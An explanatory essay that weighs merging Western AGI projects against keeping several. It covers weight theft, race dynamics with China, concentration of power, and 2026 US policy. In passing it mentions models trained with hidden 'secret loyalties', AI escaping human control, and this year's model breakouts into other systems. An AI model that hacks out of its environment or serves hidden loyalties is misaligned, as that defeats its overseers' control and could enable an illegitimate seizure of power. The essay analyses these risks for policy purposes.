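*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest comparison of one project with several. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, which calls it a rough research note. Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, though it thinks being very confident either way is a mistake.

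Merging AI projects removes some of the ways to steal model weights. There are fewer security systems that might fail, perhaps fewer models to guard, and more money to guard them with. But the number of staff and buildings depends on how much work the merged project does. In a follow-up discussion, one of the note's co-authors imagined a national project with 1,000 employees replacing three companies with 100 each, which could leave more people to bribe.

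Forethought also expects a merged project to attract stronger attacks, and sooner. If China concluded from the merger that the United States was staking everything on AGI, it might put far more effort into stealing the weights before the new defences were ready. Forethought therefore thinks merging is more likely to keep weights from other thieves than from China, which has the most skill and the strongest motive. This weakens the case for a national project as a response to China, since SL4 should already stop most of the other thieves.

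Readers disputed this in the comments on a forum copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. One commenter supposed that China would have a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a merged project. With three separate projects, China would have to divide its efforts, so its chance against each might be only 33 per cent. But it would need to succeed only once, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. For the three projects together to be as safe as the merged one, China's chance against each would have to be no more than about 21 per cent.

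The same arithmetic makes the single-digit target harder for a consortium. If China had a 9 per cent chance of getting into each of three protected companies, it would have about a 25 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Each company would have to keep the chance below about 3.5 per cent for the total to stay under 10 per cent. These figures assume independent attempts, so they may overstate the consortium's risk. If all three companies used the same guards, chips and software, an attack that failed against one would probably fail against the others.

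A co-author of the note replied that several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as a single project, and guessed that the US government could bring between two and five projects to SL4 and perhaps SL5. No evidence supports that number, which matters because a protected consortium is not an option if the government has enough vetted staff and secure buildings for only one SL5 project.

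Another commenter objected that the note should have compared the options at the same level of capability rather than at the same date. A merged project might attract earlier attacks only because it reached dangerous capabilities earlier. A model with given abilities is equally worth stealing whoever trained it, so better security should make theft less likely. The co-author answered that China would try harder even at the same level of capability, because it would see the merger as a sign that the United States meant to dominate.

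Their underlying disagreement was about what drives Chinese espionage. Merging projects helps if the driver is the model's value, but could make theft more likely if it is American behaviour. In the commenter's example, though, the attacks would have to raise China's chance from 50 to over 70 per cent before one project was worse than three. By September 2026 China's security minister was already warning about particular American models, which suggests that Chinese officials watch capabilities closely and may not need a merger to alert them.

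### Racing and the concentration of power

A merged project would have more computing power than any one company, which could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety. But Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that it would. A large state project may be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And a government that set up a project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even if its lead were long enough to allow it.

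Merging would also end the race between American companies. Forethought discounts this benefit because regulation could slow the companies without a merger, and because companies sometimes compete to look safer. The co-author who defended the note later became more worried about racing, and now thinks two projects are probably better than either one or six.

Forethought's main objection is that a national project could concentrate power. With no Western competitor, the project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone outside it would fall further behind. It would also be close to the president, and few outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. Someone inside would run less risk of discovery if they trained the models to have "secret loyalties" (hidden biases in favour of a small group). At worst, that group might use the models to seize power permanently.

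A government could reduce these dangers by limiting the project to initial training and safety tests, while private companies adapted and sold the models. Forethought doubts that such limits would last, because a powerful project could ignore them, whereas companies with competitors have to keep selling to survive. Some remedies would also weaken security. For example, Forethought suggests that a leading developer might have to sell the weights of somewhat weaker models to other projects, which would spread power but leave more copies to guard.

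Readers who think AI is very likely to escape human control may accept a higher risk of dictatorship in exchange for less racing. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and says a higher estimate could change its conclusion.

### Provoking the rival

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such a race would be against the interests of any country that joined it, including the winner.

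Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a game between two countries. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this game leaves out most of the danger of racing and overstates the benefit of winning, since the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the rest.

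If racing alone is so dangerous that it is worth 2.5 points instead of 4, a country does best to hold back when its rival holds back, and to race only when its rival races. The outcome then depends on what each country expects the other to do, and a national project gives the rival a strong reason to expect a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent who was certain to race. They deny that China is certain to race, and argue that American choices influence what China does.

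They also cite *The Manhattan Trap*, a 2024 paper by Katzke and Futerman, on the danger of preventive war. The belief that AGI will let one country dominate its rivals is a reason to race, but it also gives a country a reason to attack before its rival's AGI is finished. Stronger security could add to this danger, because if China can't steal the model, it may see sabotage or war as the only ways left to avoid defeat.

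Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that racing without safeguards produces a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Test scores are a poor measure of a lead, and Abiri is criticising deregulation rather than state projects. Still, a project that gained just a few months would be worthwhile only if its drawbacks were small.

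A state project does not have to be a race, because a government could protect its developers while limiting their speed, and invite foreign inspectors to confirm this. In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, however, a co-author expected any merger to be part of "a big beat China push", as the commission's proposal was. A protected consortium might alarm China less, because it would look more like guarding an existing industry than launching a national effort. It would probably still cause some alarm, since Hendrycks and colleagues fear that fortifying even existing projects would alarm rivals.

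### Which option is worth its cost

The harms of rivalry and concentrated power are no smaller if the thief is careful. The next table adds them to the running example. Its figures are invented or carried over from earlier estimates, and the last two columns are in percentage points of catastrophe risk.

| Option | Fall in China's probability of theft | Other benefits | Fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
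| State help | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mandatory SL4 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Protected consortium at SL5 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Single national project at SL5 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The other benefits of SL4 come from keeping out weaker states. SL5 adds protection against sabotage, escapes and broken agreements. It loses two points for expense and delay and one for slower safety research. The national project loses two more points than SL5, one for a fiercer rivalry with China and one for concentrated power. Merging projects is assumed to make theft slightly less likely, although Forethought thinks it might not.

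A theft by China does harm equal to *s* · (*A* + *M*) + *E*, where *s* is 0.5, *M* is two points and *E* is 0.8 points. With shared failures, that comes to 11.8 points if the safety gap is 20 points, and 1.8 points if the gap is zero or negative. Multiplying by the fall in the probability of theft, adding the other benefits and subtracting the costs gives the net benefit of each option:

| Option | Shared failures, gap +20 | Shared failures, gap zero or negative | Independent failures, gap +20 | Independent failures, gap zero | Independent failures, gap −5 |
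|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State help | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Mandatory SL4 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Protected consortium | 2.7 | −1.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Single national project | 1.3 | −3.2 | 2.9 | −1.2 | −2.2 |

The protected consortium does best if the developer is much safer than the thief, while mandatory SL4 does best if the two are equally safe or the thief is safer. The exception is if the thief were safer and only the winner's care affected the outcome. Mandatory SL4 would then have about no net benefit, and state help would be the only option with any benefit, though a tiny one.

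If failures are shared, the consortium becomes a better choice than mandatory SL4 at a gap of about 12 points. The best guess for China was five, with a plausible range that reaches 20, so a reader could reasonably prefer either. If failures are independent, the consortium becomes better at about three points. The harm to safety research matters as much as the gap. Without that one-point penalty, the consortium would be better from just under four points even with shared failures, which is below the best guess for China.

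A government that also counts the rival's gain in power has more reason to choose the consortium. Assuming shared failures, the earlier value for that gain, and the best guess for China's gap, the consortium is worth 0.7 points to the US government and mandatory SL4 is worth 0.9.

The single national project is never the best option in the table. When failures are shared and the gap is large, merging would have to cut the probability of theft by China by a further 17 percentage points to beat the consortium. With no gap, no reduction would be enough, because a theft does only 1.8 points of harm and merging does two. Someone who thinks China is as careful as the United States, and that both would fail in the same cases, therefore can't use the danger of theft to justify merging.

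Merging projects might still be worthwhile for a reason unrelated to theft. A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic, and argued that more projects mean more draws. If three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 27 per cent. Merging them into one project with the same 10 per cent chance would remove 17 percentage points of risk, far more than any figure in the table, but it would remove none if the three would all fail in the same cases.

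A co-author of the note replied that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe, and that one success might show the others how to do it. A merged project could also be less careful than today's companies, especially if its leaders were racing China, and some commenters expected the Trump administration to appoint people who would ignore the dangers. The urn argument supports having fewer developers, and it would be just as strong if nobody could steal weights. A government could also reduce the number of developers by licensing only one or two companies to train the most dangerous models.

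### American policy in late 2026

The United States has not adopted any of the stronger options. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government spend up to a month vetting the most advanced systems for national-security risks before their public release. Companies can decline to take part (Newsday, 2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and a national-security memorandum issued four days later as more cautious than the administration's earlier approach. But vetting before release would miss models that companies use only internally, which are the most valuable to steal.

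According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), outsiders can't fully judge the vetting scheme because the White House has kept its framework private. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

On 29 September, Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control:

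- internal monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and use
- a company team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports.

The accord does not mention protecting weights, stopping spies or reaching any security level, judging by the clause-by-clause account in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It does mention cybersecurity, but as one of the areas where a model's abilities could be dangerous. It also requires companies to make sure their models don't hack into other systems. This requirement responds to the year's breakouts and would hinder a thief only by accident. The signatories could add weight security to what the auditors check, which would be an easy first step towards mandatory standards.

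The accord creates no new legal duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The text allows that Congress might later turn the commitments into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

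Binding rules have some support. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation of the most capable systems, the same week as a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act. OpenAI's plan would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The June order and the September accord both leave development in private hands, so neither takes up the commission's 2024 proposal for a government project.

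International cooperation, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer to racing, has also advanced little. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). If that remains American policy, China would have more reason to treat a national project as a threat and less chance to find out whether it was.
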